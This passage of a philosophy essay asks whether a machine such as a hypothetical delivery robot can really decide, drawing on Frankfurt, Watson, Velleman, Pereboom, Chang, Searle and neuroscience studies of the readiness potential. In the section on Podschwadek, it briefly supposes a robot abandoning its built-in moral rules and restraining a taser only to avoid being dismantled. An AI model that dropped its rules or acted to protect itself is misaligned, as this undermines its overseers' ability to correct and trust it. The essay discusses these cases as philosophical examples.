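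Commenters on the post doubted that the agent would escape its starting point, and one called the initial evaluation "extremely central". The author replied that some convergence from different starting points seems likely, but that nobody knows how much and experiments would have to show it. To see what the experiments would look for, suppose one agent starts by valuing help for strangers at 0 and another at 8. If each round of reasoning moves an agent halfway towards 4, the first goes to 2, 3 and 3.5 while the second goes to 6, 5 and 4.5, and after ten rounds they are practically identical. If reasoning only finds better means to whatever an agent already values, they stay at 0 and 8. In both cases the agents reason and could revise their evaluations, but the starting point stops mattering only in the first. Step 5 of the later argument assumes an answer to whether good reasoning moves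 agents towards a shared value in this way.

Human history is hard to use as evidence for convergence. One commenter pointed out that people influence one another, so agreement among them could just be the spread of one culture, as with Coca-Cola and jeans. Another suggested that teaching sociopaths about other people's values may only make them better manipulators. Even according to the post, in a very simple environment where reasoning brought no advantage, the agent would never learn to reason and would keep the values its designer gave it.

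A third commenter asked how this agent is any freer than a program that maximises a fixed quantity, except that changes in its values are harder for us to predict. The author answered that one can always describe the whole process as maximising something fixed, just as one can describe it in terms of physics, but that it may be more useful to think of the values as changing. This seems right, because a person's values can change after years of thought even if a complete theory of her brain would have predicted the change.

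### Why a second-order desire should count for more

The force design illustrates a difficulty for Frankfurt. Suppose the delivery robot considers permanently reducing the weight of its habits. Judged worth supports the change with a strength of 4 and habit opposes it with a strength of 3, so the robot makes the change. If habit had a strength of 6, the robot would not have made the change, even though its judgement of what was worth doing was the same. The robot's preference about its own motives is one more number in the sum, and it isn't clear why this number represents what *the robot* wants any better than habit does.

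The philosopher Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that Frankfurt's second-order volitions are just more desires. If someone can be a wanton about first-order desires, with no preference about which prevails, he can also be a wanton about second-order ones. A third-order desire would only move the problem up a level. Either the series goes on forever, or it stops at a desire that the person has not endorsed.

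Frankfurt anticipated the regress of higher-order desires in 1971, saying that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels. Watson thought it arbitrary to stop at that desire. In 1987 Frankfurt compared the person to someone checking a sum, who can reasonably stop after the second check if she is confident that further checks would give the same answer. In 1992 he proposed that a person endorses a desire if she is satisfied with it, meaning that she has reflected on her situation and has no tendency to want it changed. Being satisfied isn't a further desire, so it doesn't start a new series of desires.

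The comparison with the sum is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, and the later proposal stops the regress. But the plain delivery robot has no tendency to change its weights either. Frankfurt excludes it by requiring reflection, which suggests that reflection matters more than the number of levels. In his 1987 version, a person makes a desire her own *by* deciding in its favour. If endorsing a motive takes a decision, endorsement can't be what turns a selection into a decision.

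Watson rejected the need for a hierarchy. He distinguished what a person values, or judges worth doing, from what motivates her. A squash player who has just lost may feel an urge to smash his racket into his opponent's face without seeing anything good about doing so. On this view, the robot's judged worth would have a special status because judging worth is evaluating, and the robot would need no attitude to its other forces. Watson later admitted that people can be half-hearted about what they judge best and wholehearted about something else. His view also applies to the robot only if the robot's (0, 4) really expresses a judgement.

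### Whether the agent has disappeared

David Velleman thought that accounts like these still left out the agent. In *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992), he describes the usual philosophical account of action, in which desires and beliefs cause an intention and the intention causes the body to move. He objects that the person does nothing in this account and is only the place where these events happen. In his example, a man meets an old friend to settle a small disagreement. The friend's remarks irritate him, his replies get sharper, and they part in anger. Afterwards he realises that weeks of accumulated grievances had formed into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution had sharpened his replies. His desires caused an intention and the intention caused the quarrel, but he didn't decide to end the friendship.

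This example is a problem for anyone who argues that the robot decides. Even if a selection that the robot stored and stuck to would work like an intention, the man in the example also had something that worked like an intention, and he hadn't settled anything. So storing a selection and sticking to it wouldn't be enough for the robot to have decided.

Velleman argues that adding a second-order volition doesn't help, because a person can be just as passive about that. He looked for a motive that does the job we think of the agent as doing, rather than concluding that some further thing inside us must act, and proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. It isn't a desire for any particular action. It drives a person's thinking about what to do, then adds its strength to whichever motive the best reasons support. A person can't critically examine this desire without relying on it,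 because the examination is itself a search for reasons.

In the robot, this motive might be a force that adds 2 to whichever option the reasons favour. Near the deadline, (6, 5) would become (6, 7) and the robot would help. If the stranger turned out to be resting, the force would add 2 to keeping the promise instead. On Velleman's account, the force would also have to make the robot look more closely at the stranger, notice that it had ignored the promise, and start again if its reasons conflicted. The reflective agent in the forum post, which wants reliable reasoning to move it, comes fairly close to this.

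A sceptic will say that this motive is just another force. Velleman would presumably agree, and ask what else the sceptic thinks a person contributes. Someone who shares Reid's belief in active power can answer that the person contributes that power. Anyone else should find it hard to explain why a motive with this role would count as the agent's participation in a human being but not in a machine.

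### Executing someone else's principles

Even if a robot reflects on its motives, somebody gave it its starting point. *Free agents* quotes a 2019 paper by the philosopher Mark Hunyadi, who argues that a machine programmed with ethical principles is an executor of those principles, which he thinks is entirely different from a moral agent. He thinks conduct is moral because of its grounds, meaning the whole process that leads up to the decision.

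His description suits a robot whose engineer wrote a line of code that adds 4 whenever the camera detects someone on the ground, but it suits other robots less well. A judge applies laws that other people wrote, yet we think she decides the case, partly because the laws don't determine how they apply to its particular facts. Whether his description fits a machine similarly depends on how much its programmed principles leave open. If they rank rescuing above waiting in every case, the reason-based courier executes a ranking when it goes to a drowning person. If a machine's only principle were to give promises and injuries their due weight, it would have to work out what weight was due on this street, which its programmer wouldn't have settled in advance.

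### Being able to reject a principle

Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, asks what would make an artificial agent deserve praise. The example is MU14, a maintenance robot at a military base. Frank, a large and slightly drunk colleague, is blocking a doorway and refuses to move. The robot has a built-in taser, and three of its beliefs are relevant:

- *Belief A:* tasering Frank would clear the doorway.
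- *Belief B:* tasering Frank would be morally impermissible.
- *Belief C:* it is morally good to accept belief B as a valid assessment of belief A, and to act on it.

If MU14 leaves Frank alone only because it expects people to dismantle it otherwise, it behaves correctly but hasn't endorsed anything. It endorses the moral rule if it holds belief C and so treats the rule as binding whether or not following it serves its other aims. Podschwadek adds that beliefs may need a separate motivating state before they lead to action, so this account alone doesn't explain what motivates the robot.

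Podschwadek then argues that an agent able to endorse its moral rules must also be able to reject them. A capable reasoner might soon find grounds to do so, because systems of moral rules contain gaps and inconsistencies. MU14 might respond by improving its rules, giving moral considerations a little less weight, or abandoning them. A manufacturer could prevent this by hard-wiring the rules, but then MU14 would be a good moral agent only in the way a sharp knife is a good knife, and nobody would have reason to praise it. It might even be impossible to stop a machine from examining its moral beliefs while leaving it free to reason about everything else.

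Most people rarely examine their moral rules, but Podschwadek argues that the ability to do so is what matters. This ability need not require freedom from determinism, on Podschwadek's account, because our practice of praising and blaming depends on whether someone can reflect in this way, and the reflection may itself be determined.

Endorsing a principle is plausibly connected with being able to reject it, but less closely with being able to act against it. Frankfurt's willing addict endorses his craving even though he can't stop taking the drug. *Free agents* points out that most people offered a choice between committing a murder and going for a walk have no real alternative to the walk, because murder conflicts so strongly with their values. They still differ from knives, because they understand what murder is and could consider why it is wrong. An agent might also reject a rule for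 moral reasons. If MU14 discovered that its rules forbade tasering Frank even when he was about to shoot someone, breaking them would hardly make it amoral.

Podschwadek discusses praise, but an agent can make a decision without deserving praise. If MU14 weighs using the taser against the risk of being dismantled and leaves Frank alone, its motive is selfish, but it may still have made a decision.

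### Manipulation and upbringing

The American philosopher Derk Pereboom has an argument that seems to threaten any agent whose motives come from a programmer. It uses four versions of a story in which a man called Plum kills a man called White for selfish reasons:

1. Neuroscientists directly manipulate Plum's brain so that he reasons selfishly and decides to kill White.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life so that he often reasons selfishly, and this leads to the same decision.
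3. Plum's family and community trained him in childhood to reason in this way.
4. Plum grew up normally in a deterministic world and turned out selfish.

In each version, Plum endorses the desires he acts on, none of them is irresistible, and he can often adjust his behaviour to moral reasons. Pereboom thinks that Plum clearly isn't responsible in the first version, and that no difference between one version and the next could make him responsible. So he isn't responsible in the fourth version either, and if determinism is true, neither is anyone else.

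The second version resembles the programming of a robot. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that robots cannot be morally responsible because other agents designed their character. The usual reply in machine ethics is that people didn't choose their genes or upbringing either, so a condition that excluded robots for this reason would exclude people too. Frankfurt agreed that only what we are matters, however we came to be that way. Watson saw no relevant difference between being shaped by nature and being shaped by someone's purposes.

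Alfred Mele's story of Ann and Beth makes this reply harder to accept. Ann is a philosopher who loves working hard. Her colleague Beth has many other interests. After failing to persuade Beth to work harder, the dean has scientists secretly give her Ann's values. Beth now works as hard as Ann and fully endorses her new life. Frankfurt's view implies that Beth's new values are as much her own as Ann's are, which many people find very hard to believe.

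John Martin Fischer distinguishes Beth, whose existing values the scientists replaced, from an agent whose designers shaped it from the start. Designing a new agent replaces no earlier values, so its ways of reasoning can be its own even if someone chose them. This distinction seems helpful. A new delivery robot is more like a baby than like Beth. It would be more like Beth if it had spent five years revising its weights and a technician then secretly reset them to suit the owner.

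Someone's motives can also be interfered with without being replaced. *Free agents* adapts another of Mele's examples, in which Alfred grows up in a cult that censors every outside idea and shapes the way he reasons. He thinks he is immune to bias but is more biased than almost anyone. Nobody replaced his earlier values, because he had none, yet his thinking doesn't seem fully his own. The cult took away his means of questioning what it taught. A robot would be in a similar position if its makers had stopped it from ever examining whether to value punctuality, but not if it could examine that value and kept it.

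Beth decides to work late, Alfred presumably decides things every day, and Pereboom says that Plum decides to kill White. These examples are about whether someone is responsible for a decision, so they would make little sense without one. The fact that an engineer supplied the robot's motives therefore doesn't show that the robot decides nothing. It matters more whether she also supplied the answer, as she does when she fixes the forces in advance.

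### Responding to reasons without deferring

Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that moral agents need to respond adequately to moral reasons and be autonomous, in the sense of governing themselves. On this account, artificial agents can respond adequately to moral reasons, but usually not while governing themselves.

The main example is an imaginary Moral Decision Machine with an enormous database of people's moral decisions and the circumstances of each. In a new situation, it finds a case that is the same in every relevant respect and does what the person did. If it had to negotiate with a hostage-taker, it would copy a past negotiator, and it would search the database again whenever something unexpected happened. Gudmunsen thinks it responds to moral reasons as well as people do, because its actions depend on the same facts as theirs.

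The Moral Decision Machine lacks autonomy because all its moral conduct relies on deference. The philosopher Alison Hills describes a woman called Eleanor who enjoys eating meat until a trustworthy friend tells her it is wrong. Eleanor believes the friend and thinks no more about it. Philosophers disagree about what is unsatisfactory about this, but one explanation is that her new belief doesn't express her own values. The machine defers in the same way on every moral question. Gudmunsen suggests that systems trained on human feedback also defer, and perhaps so do language models that learn from human writing.

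The machine probably doesn't respond to reasons as well as Gudmunsen thinks. It might copy a patient negotiator for an hour, then switch to copying an aggressive one who storms the building. Gudmunsen accepts this and says the machine would seem erratic but not incompetent. But the reasons for being patient at the start often depend on staying patient later. A series of steps that different people had good reasons to take can still be a bad plan, and no one, including the machine, would have decided on it.

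Gudmunsen's wider argument tries to distinguish designed agents from people with an ordinary upbringing. An agent isn't autonomous in doing something if another agent's action is the *causal source* of what it does, meaning the earlier factor most strongly and reliably connected with it across a range of circumstances. Parents influence their children, but they usually aren't the causal source of most of what their children do, because the children's own reasoning and evolved desires are more strongly connected with it. Severe indoctrination is an exception. Designed machines normally aren't autonomous by this test, because their designers would have built them differently if they had wanted different behaviour. Gudmunsen thinks some designed agents could still pass it. If a programmer set up an artificial environment in which agents evolved, evolution would be the causal source of their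 actions.

This condition has some odd results. Mele describes a version of Beth who acquires Ann's values by passing through a strange electrical field. Gudmunsen accepts that she remains autonomous if the field was an accident, but not if somebody arranged it. Yet in both cases Beth wakes up with the same values and has had the same opportunity to question them, so it is hard to see why she should own her new love of work in only one case.

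More machines may meet the condition than Gudmunsen intends. The delivery robot that predicts outcomes stops for the stranger when its phone works and drives on when the phone is broken. Its engineer did the same thing in both cases, so the factor that varies with the robot's action is its own prediction. Gudmunsen answers that one can trace all the details of a designed agent's actions back to its design. But one can also trace a child's actions back to the parents' decision to conceive, and Gudmunsen says, surely correctly, that this decision is necessary for what the child does but is not its causal source. The engineer who fixed all three forces in advance is a much better candidate for the source of what her robot does. But an engineer whose robot reasons about situations she never considered may not know what it will do until she watches it.

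## Ties and hard choices

If a decision faculty does more than rank attractions, one would expect it to affect the choice when options tie. An engineer can create a tie by lowering the delivery robot's judged worth for helping from 4 to 2. Habit still contributes (3, 0) and sympathy (0, 1), so the totals are (3, 3), and the rule "take the option with the highest total" no longer identifies a single option.

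The robot will still act. When two numbers tie for the largest in a list, the usual functions for finding the position of the largest return the earlier one, so the robot would keep its promise because the engineer happened to list K before H. If she had entered the forces in tenths, as 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, the robot would probably help the stranger instead because of a rounding error. Computers store these fractions inexactly, and in standard arithmetic 0.1 + 0.2 comes out very slightly larger than 0.3.

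### Buridan's ass

The traditional example of a tie is Buridan's ass, which starves because it has no reason to choose one of two piles of hay over the other. It is named after the fourteenth-century French philosopher Jean Buridan, although the donkey doesn't appear in his surviving works.

Samuel Clarke thought that a mind differs from a balance because it can act even when two options are equally good, whereas equal weights leave a balance at rest. Leibniz thought that Buridan's donkey could never face two perfectly equal options, because no plane through the middle of the animal could divide the universe into two identical halves. He may well have been right, but a difference between two options isn't always a reason to prefer one. For example, one tin of tomatoes may have a smudge on its label that another lacks, but a shopper who notices it still has no reason to prefer either tin.

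People almost never stay stuck between equally attractive options, and neither does the robot. The ability to break a tie therefore can't distinguish something that makes decisions from a device that doesn't, although the way an agent breaks the tie might.

### Picking a tin

In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser described how the shopper resolves a tie. They used "selecting" as the general word for both choosing and picking. Choosing is selecting an option because one has a reason to prefer it. Picking is selecting when one cannot have both options, has no preference between them, and would rather have either than neither. They thought someone who picks becomes, in effect, a chance device.

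That makes a random number generator look like a good picker. Like the shopper, it has no reason to take one tin over another. But her choice may be less random than the generator's. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. About 40% named the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left, and they explained their answers by the quality of the stockings. These shoppers were more like a program that favours a position in a list than like a random number generator.

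The shopper, however, sees that either tin would do and that standing in the aisle would be silly, so she has a good reason to pick one, even though she has no reason to pick the left-hand tin in particular. One could say that she *chooses* to pick. In the robot's case, the engineer made that choice when she wrote the code that draws a number to break a tie. The shopper also sticks with her pick once the tin is in her basket. A robot that drew a new number every second would waver, as Winfield's robot did between two "humans" and as the reason-based courier might between two unranked rules.

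An engineer could supply most of what the robot lacks by programming it to detect that its totals are equal, estimate that further reasoning wouldn't be worthwhile, pick an option at random, and store the result until something relevant changed. It would then imitate the shopper fairly well. She seems to have settled what to do by forming an intention. If she did, deciding on an option doesn't require a reason to prefer it, so the robot's random method wouldn't disqualify it. The sceptic would instead have to deny that the stored result is an intention.

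### Picking and choosing in the brain

Picking became important in neuroscience because it is easy to study. In 1983 Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked people to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it and to report when they had become aware of the urge. A slow build-up of electrical activity over the brain's movement areas, called the readiness potential, began about 350 milliseconds before the reported time. Some researchers concluded that the brain decides before the person is aware of it. But it made no difference when Libet's volunteers moved, so they were picking a moment rather than choosing one.

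Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) compared deliberate and arbitrary decisions in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*. They recruited 20 people from the California Institute of Technology and the surrounding community, and analysed data from 18. The volunteers first rated 50 real charities and campaigning organisations, some of them on opposite sides of disputes such as gun control. They then saw the organisations in pairs and pressed a left or right key, 360 times in all. In deliberate blocks, the organisation they chose might receive $1,000 through a lottery. In arbitrary blocks, both organisations might receive $500 whichever key the volunteer pressed. The screens and finger movements were otherwise nearly the same.

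The volunteers clearly treated the two kinds of block differently:

| | Deliberate | Arbitrary |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to respond | 2.33 seconds | 0.99 seconds |
| Agreement with the volunteer's earlier ratings | 91% | 52% |
| Extra time when the two ratings were close | 0.39 seconds | 0.02 seconds |

Maoz and colleagues found a readiness potential before the arbitrary presses, but none that they could distinguish from zero before the deliberate ones. They explain this with a model of two parallel processes, each a race to a threshold like the ones in the drift-diffusion model. One process accumulates the values of the options and determines deliberate choices. The other accumulates mostly noise and produces an arbitrary press when the noise crosses its threshold. If researchers average the recordings backwards from each arbitrary press, they include the noise as it rises, so the average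 looks like a build-up towards a decision that the brain had already made.

In this model, a person picking a key resembles a robot that breaks a tie by drawing a random number, while a person choosing a charity resembles a robot that compares totals. This would count against the view that ties reveal a special faculty of decision, because drawing a random number takes less intelligence than comparing totals.

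The evidence that the readiness potential was absent is weaker than the evidence that it was reduced. The statistics that can support an absence were inconclusive with the original baseline and right at the conventional threshold with another. Maoz and colleagues accept that the signal may have been much smaller rather than absent. They also say the study doesn't show that consciousness is more involved in deliberate decisions.

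Later experiments have given conflicting results. Blignaut and van den Heever (2022), in *Prevalence of a Late Readiness Potential During a Deliberate Decision-Making Task*, showed volunteers pairs of real crimes and asked them which offender to convict or which to acquit. In deliberate blocks, the volunteers believed the cases were unsolved and their answers would help select a jury for a mock trial. In arbitrary blocks, they believed the cases were solved and nobody would evaluate their answers. Readiness potentials appeared before both kinds of response in the 24 people analysed. But the researchers filtered out slow changes in the signal, so they mainly tested the part of the readiness potential that begins about 300 milliseconds before a movement. Their arbitrary condition was also a doubtful case of picking, since someone who reads about a theft and a murder may well have an opinion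 even if nobody will use it.

*A multi-measurement study of the relation between deliberation and volition* (2025), by Pech, Caspar and colleagues, including Maoz, found the opposite of the 2019 result. Fifty volunteers squeezed a handgrip to choose between two options, which earned them money in some blocks and nothing in others. The readiness potential was stronger before the rewarded choices, though only some of the comparisons were conclusive. Pech and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the conflict. Their volunteers had to wait at least a second before responding, were earning money for themselves rather than for a charity, and could compare the options as plain quantities. They also mention two studies that found no significant difference, one using a video game about saving a whale and the other comparing bungee jumps from 192 metres and from one metre.

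So different studies have found the readiness potential to be absent or reduced, about the same, or stronger before choices that matter. The theory behind Maoz and colleagues' model is also unsettled. *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* (2023) describes the evidence that random fluctuations produce the readiness potential as "so far only indirect". Picking and choosing probably differ in the brain somehow, given how differently people behave when doing each, but the readiness potential isn't yet a reliable way to tell them apart.

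Another result from Pech and colleagues bears on the idea that people really decide when choices are hard. The volunteers reported that rewarded choices felt more willed than unrewarded ones, but making the rewarded choices harder, by having the options differ in two respects instead of one, did not change how willed they felt. The choices were hard only as calculations, however, and each had a right answer.

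### Swanepoel and Corks on ties in AI

Picking seems a poor way to settle something important. Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, argue that people have a better way and that AI systems lack it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Making decisions is part of what makes something an agent.
2. Agents sometimes face ties, in which they have equal reasons for two options.
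3. When a tie matters, an agent can break it by creating a reason. It takes some consideration to be its reason for one option, and the consideration gains weight from this act of will.
4. The ability to create such reasons, which Ruth Chang calls voluntarist reasons, is a hallmark of agency.
5. AI systems break ties by logic, mathematics, arbitrary rules or randomness.
6. None of these methods creates a voluntarist reason.
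7. So AI systems, as people currently build them, lack a hallmark of agency.

Steps 1 and 2 are fairly safe. To illustrate step 3, Swanepoel and Corks imagine a manager with two equally suitable candidates for a job. She rereads their applications, finds nothing to separate them, and makes one candidate's membership of a debating club her reason to hire that person. If debating is useful in the job, it was already a reason and there was no tie. If it isn't, the other candidate could fairly complain and might well prefer a coin toss. Creating a reason seems much more appropriate when someone is choosing her own career than when she is distributing something that other people want.

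Step 4 is also stronger than it needs to be. Swanepoel and Corks suggest that created reasons may explain why people rarely get stuck, but arbitrary picking explains this just as well. A manager who tossed a coin would have decided to toss it, and nobody would think her less of an agent.

Their evidence for step 5 comes from classifiers, programs that sort things into categories. Several neural networks look at a photograph and vote, and the vote may be split equally between "dog" and "cat". The program can then do one of four things:

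- *Logic.* It can favour whichever animal was more common in its training data.
- *Mathematics.* It can compare how confident the networks were, or find the most similar picture it has already seen.
- *Arbitrary rules.* It can follow the network with the lowest number in the code.
- *Randomness.* It can draw a number.

This example is flawed because the animal is a dog or a cat whatever anyone decides. The training data and the similar picture are further evidence about which it is, so it is right to consult them. A person who couldn't tell, and who simply committed herself to its being a dog, would be making a mistake. Voluntarist reasons are supposed to help an agent settle what to do, but the classifier has to settle what to believe. Swanepoel and Corks say that hiring programs may use the same methods. That is plausible, but if they do, step 6 is true of them partly because nobody tried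 to build anything else.

A language model could easily be made to imitate the manager. If asked to choose between the candidates, it might write that debating had settled the choice. Its explanation might be a rationalisation, and so might hers. Swanepoel and Corks would presumably answer that the model hasn't willed anything, since they think an agent needs a conception of itself to create a reason. Their argument depends more on this separate requirement than on the tie.

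### Neither better nor equal

Swanepoel and Corks describe hard choices as ties, but Chang thinks that many of them aren't ties at all. Her reason is the small-improvement argument. Suppose that a doctor runs a remote clinic, which will treat 1,000 patients this year if she stays. Her elderly father is ill and wants her to come home. The argument would go like this:

1. After careful thought, the doctor concludes that neither staying nor going home is better.
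2. If the two were equally good, any improvement to staying, however small, would make it better than going home, just as a grain of sand tips a balance with equal weights.
3. Staying would be slightly better if the clinic could treat 1,001 patients.
4. But staying would still not be better than going home. One more patient doesn't resolve her difficulty.
5. So the two options were not equally good to begin with.

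Chang argues that the doctor's options are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal. Chang calls such options "on a par". If the clinic had only a few colds to treat this year, going home would clearly be better, so the options would be comparable. One could then improve the clinic's work one patient at a time, up to 1,000 patients, and it is hard to believe that one more patient could suddenly make comparison impossible.

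Other philosophers explain the case differently. Joseph Raz thought such options are incomparable, and John Broome thinks it is vague which is better, much as it can be vague whether a man is bald. Someone could also reject step 1 and say one option is better but the doctor can't tell which. Chang answers this objection with choices such as tea or coffee, where people know their own tastes well enough to be sure that neither drink is better for them. That answer is less convincing for the doctor, who could easily be wrong about what she owes her father.

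Whichever explanation is right, the robot's arithmetic misrepresents cases of this kind. Of any two totals, one is larger or they are equal. When both totals are 3, raising judged worth from 2 to 2.1 makes helping win, so the robot treats every hard choice as a tie that any small improvement would break. An engineer can partly repair the design. Suppose the engineer doesn't know how to weigh judged worth against habit, and lets judged worth count for anything between half and twice its face value. The total for helping is then between 2 and 5, while the total for the promise remains 3, so neither option wins under every weighting. If judged worth rises to 2.1, the total for helping increases under every weighting, to between 2.05 and 5.2, but it still doesn't always exceed 3. A program can therefore reproduce the pattern in the doctor's case, but we can't tell from the pattern alone whether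 Chang, Raz or Broome has explained it correctly.

### Creating a reason

Chang's example of a hard choice is between becoming a philosopher and becoming a trapeze artist. Someone who has examined every reason could toss a coin, but that seems a bad way to choose a career. They could also go over their reasons again, or commit themselves to one option, for instance by making their secret love of sequins their reason to join the circus. Chang thinks people partly make themselves who they are through such commitments, and she calls those who never make them drifters.

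Chang holds that people can create reasons by willing them only when their *given* reasons, the ones that don't depend on their will, fail to settle the choice. This is Chang's answer to the worry that, if willing a reason is enough to have one, a man could give himself a reason to abandon his children. The man's given reasons already settle that choice, so he can't create a reason to leave.

Chang argues that AI designers wrongly assume that two options must be equally good if neither is better, so their machines don't recognise hard choices. She would like machines to identify such choices and leave them to people, who can commit themselves to an option.

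An engineer might also try to build the commitment. Suppose the robot's totals for keeping the promise and helping are (3, 3). It draws a number, helps, and stores a bonus of 1 for helping in similar situations. Next time the totals are (3, 4), and it helps without drawing. This breaks Chang's rule because if the given reasons came to (3.5, 3), the bonus would change the totals to (3.5, 4), and the robot would help even though its given reasons favoured the promise. The program therefore has to apply the bonus only when the given reasons don't produce a winner.

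With that correction, the robot does a surprising amount of what Chang describes. Its commitment lasts, affects later cases, and gives way when the given reasons are clear. If two identical robots drew different numbers on their first day, one would gradually become reliably kind to strangers and the other reliably punctual.

Chang probably wouldn't be satisfied, because the random draw settled the matter and the bonus only recorded the result. She thinks a commitment comes from the agent's own will. But it is hard to say what the will contributes. If the woman joins the circus because she already loved sequins more than books, that love was one of her given reasons and should have counted earlier. If nothing explains why she committed to the circus, her choice starts to resemble a draw followed by loyalty to the result. Chang can give Reid's answer, that the woman herself is the explanation,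 but active power is no easier to detect in a hard choice than in an easy one.

The woman and the robot may still differ in what happens after they choose. The woman will probably come to care about the circus, which will affect what she notices and whom she befriends, whereas the robot has gained one point. This difference counts against this robot, though a richer program might do better. Drifters, who don't commit themselves to anything in Chang's sense, also make decisions. A doctor who goes home because flights happen to be cheap that week has surely decided to go. If only people can create reasons, machines lack something valuable, but they might still make decisions.

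### What remains after a moral dilemma

Ties are easy to confuse with moral dilemmas. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane, in *Moral Dilemmas*, define a genuine dilemma as a situation in which there is a strong moral reason against every available action, and in which it is appropriate to feel conflicted both about what to do and about what one ends up doing. A tie concerns which option is better, and a dilemma concerns what one has to do to somebody in either case. Each can occur without the other:

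| | Nobody is seriously wronged | Someone has a serious complaint either way |
|---|---|---|
| One option is better | Missing a coffee with a friend to help a child who has collapsed | A soldier leaves injured civilians because stopping would put his unit's lives at risk |
| Neither option is better | Two identical tins | Two sick boys need the only available liver |

Some philosophers go further and think there are dilemmas in which every option is wrong. The usual example is Sophie's choice, in which a mother must choose which of her two children will die, or else lose both. Others reply that she does nothing wrong if she does the best she can, however terrible it feels.

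The delivery robot's situation closely resembles the coffee case, which Demaree-Cotton and Kahane call a trivial trade-off. An injured stranger matters far more than a punctual parcel, unless the parcel contains something like insulin. So when the engineer lowers judged worth to 2, the choice is still easy, but the robot is now wrong about it. The robot's attractions have equal totals, but the moral reasons may be far from equal.

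After a genuine dilemma, people often feel guilt, regret or self-doubt, even if they think they did the right thing. The philosopher Bernard Williams called attention to this in 1965, and psychologists now call it moral residue. One might take it as a sign that someone really made a decision, and its absence as a sign that the robot didn't. People expect hard choices to trouble whoever makes them. In research that Demaree-Cotton and Kahane review, participants were outraged at anyone who found it easy to trade one sacred value against another. A machine that allocated the liver in a millisecond would presumably outrage them too.

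But people can feel regret without having made a decision, and decide without feeling regret. Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel terrible in a way that a passenger would not, although he decided nothing that led to the death. A surgeon hardened by years of emergencies may decide which patient to treat and feel no regret. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane make the related point that a choice between innocent lives is a dilemma even for someone too jaded to experience it as one.

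A remaining duty is easier to look for in a machine than regret is. If the woman on her way to work stops for the stranger, she still owes her colleagues an explanation and should make up the work if she can. Once the plain delivery robot has compared 3 with 5, habit's 3 has no further effect. An engineer could change this by making the robot record the broken promise, send the customer an apology, and offer a new delivery time. That would be good evidence that the promise still counted after it was outweighed. It wouldn't be evidence of a decision, because the customer would be owed the same message if a flat tyre had stopped the robot beside the stranger.

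## Whether a simulated decision is real, and whether deciding needs experience

Suppose the engineer gives the delivery robot most of what it has lacked so far, so that it predicts outcomes, stores its selection and sticks to it, questions its own weights, and apologises when it breaks a promise. A sceptic can accept all this and still object that the robot only simulates a decision, as a weather program simulates a storm. She can also object that only something with experiences can decide, and that the robot has none. People often make these objections together, but either could be right without the other.

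### Storms and sums

The American philosopher John Searle makes the comparison with the weather in *Minds, Brains and Programs* (1980). He points out that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched, and asks why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

To support this, he imagines himself in a room with a rulebook, written in English, for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and his answers look like a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives his general argument roughly as follows:

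1. Programs are purely formal. They operate on symbols according to their shape, whatever the symbols mean.
2. Minds have contents, meaning that their states are about things.
3. Operating on symbols by their shape isn't enough to give them content.
4. So running a program isn't enough to have a mind.

This conclusion applies to deciding because an intention is about something, such as stopping for a stranger. If Searle is right, no program has intentions just because of the steps it carries out. He thinks giving the program a body wouldn't change this. If he sat inside a robot, receiving symbols from its camera and sending out others that moved its legs, he still wouldn't know what any of them meant. The delivery robot's K and H would mean "promise" and "help" only to its engineer. Searle accepts that machines can think, because he regards brains as machines, but he holds that a thinking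 machine needs causal powers equivalent to a brain's.

Functionalists, who think that a state is a belief or an intention because of what it does, have a reply. According to David Chalmers, in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, a computer can replicate a property, and not merely simulate it, if the property is an *organisational invariant*. Such a property survives any change that preserves the pattern of causal interaction among a system's parts. Flying and digestion are his examples of properties that don't survive, and adding makes a natural contrast:

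| Property | A change that preserves the pattern | Does the property survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Flying | Moving the aeroplane to the ground | No |
| Digesting | Gradually replacing the parts of the gut with metal | No, because the gut stops breaking down food |
| Adding | Replacing an adding machine's gears with transistors | Yes |

Deciding seems to be like adding, in that a system that simulates it really does it. An intention is distinctive because it settles a question, shapes later plans and leads to action. If surgeons replaced the woman's neurons one by one with chips that did the same jobs, she would still stop for the stranger, stay until help came and phone her office. It is hard to name anything her decision would then lack, in the way a simulated storm lacks water, unless it is meaning or experience.

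Searle would say that a simulated decision lacks meaning, and he says the same about sums. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains that on the view he calls "weak AI", even a computer's calculation is only "as-if calculation". So he needn't accept that a simulated calculation is a calculation. He is right that the total on a pocket calculator is about money only because somebody uses it that way. The robot's 5 depends less on interpreters, since it makes the robot stop beside an injured person whether or not anybody reads it.

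The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats Chalmers's parody of Searle's argument: recipes are formal, nothing formal is enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't enough to make a cake. The parody shows that a running program is a physical process with effects that its written instructions don't have. But a cake also needs flour and an oven, and the robot's states may likewise need the right connections to streets and strangers to be about anything.

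Chalmers's functionalist argument covers only systems that share the causal organisation of a mind in fine detail, which for a brain probably means at the level of neurons or somewhat above it. A model made of three pairs of numbers might correctly predict that the woman will stop, but it shares almost none of her causal organisation. So the delivery robot can't count as deciding on the grounds that it resembles her, and it can do so only if its own states do what intentions do.

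Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, holds, against Chalmers, that computation can simulate the causal structure of cognition but cannot implement it. Thinking would then be like flying, which a computer can simulate but not do. Even then, he adds, we would still have to explain what feeling contributes to what we do, and he suspects that this problem may be insoluble.

### A decision in a simulated street

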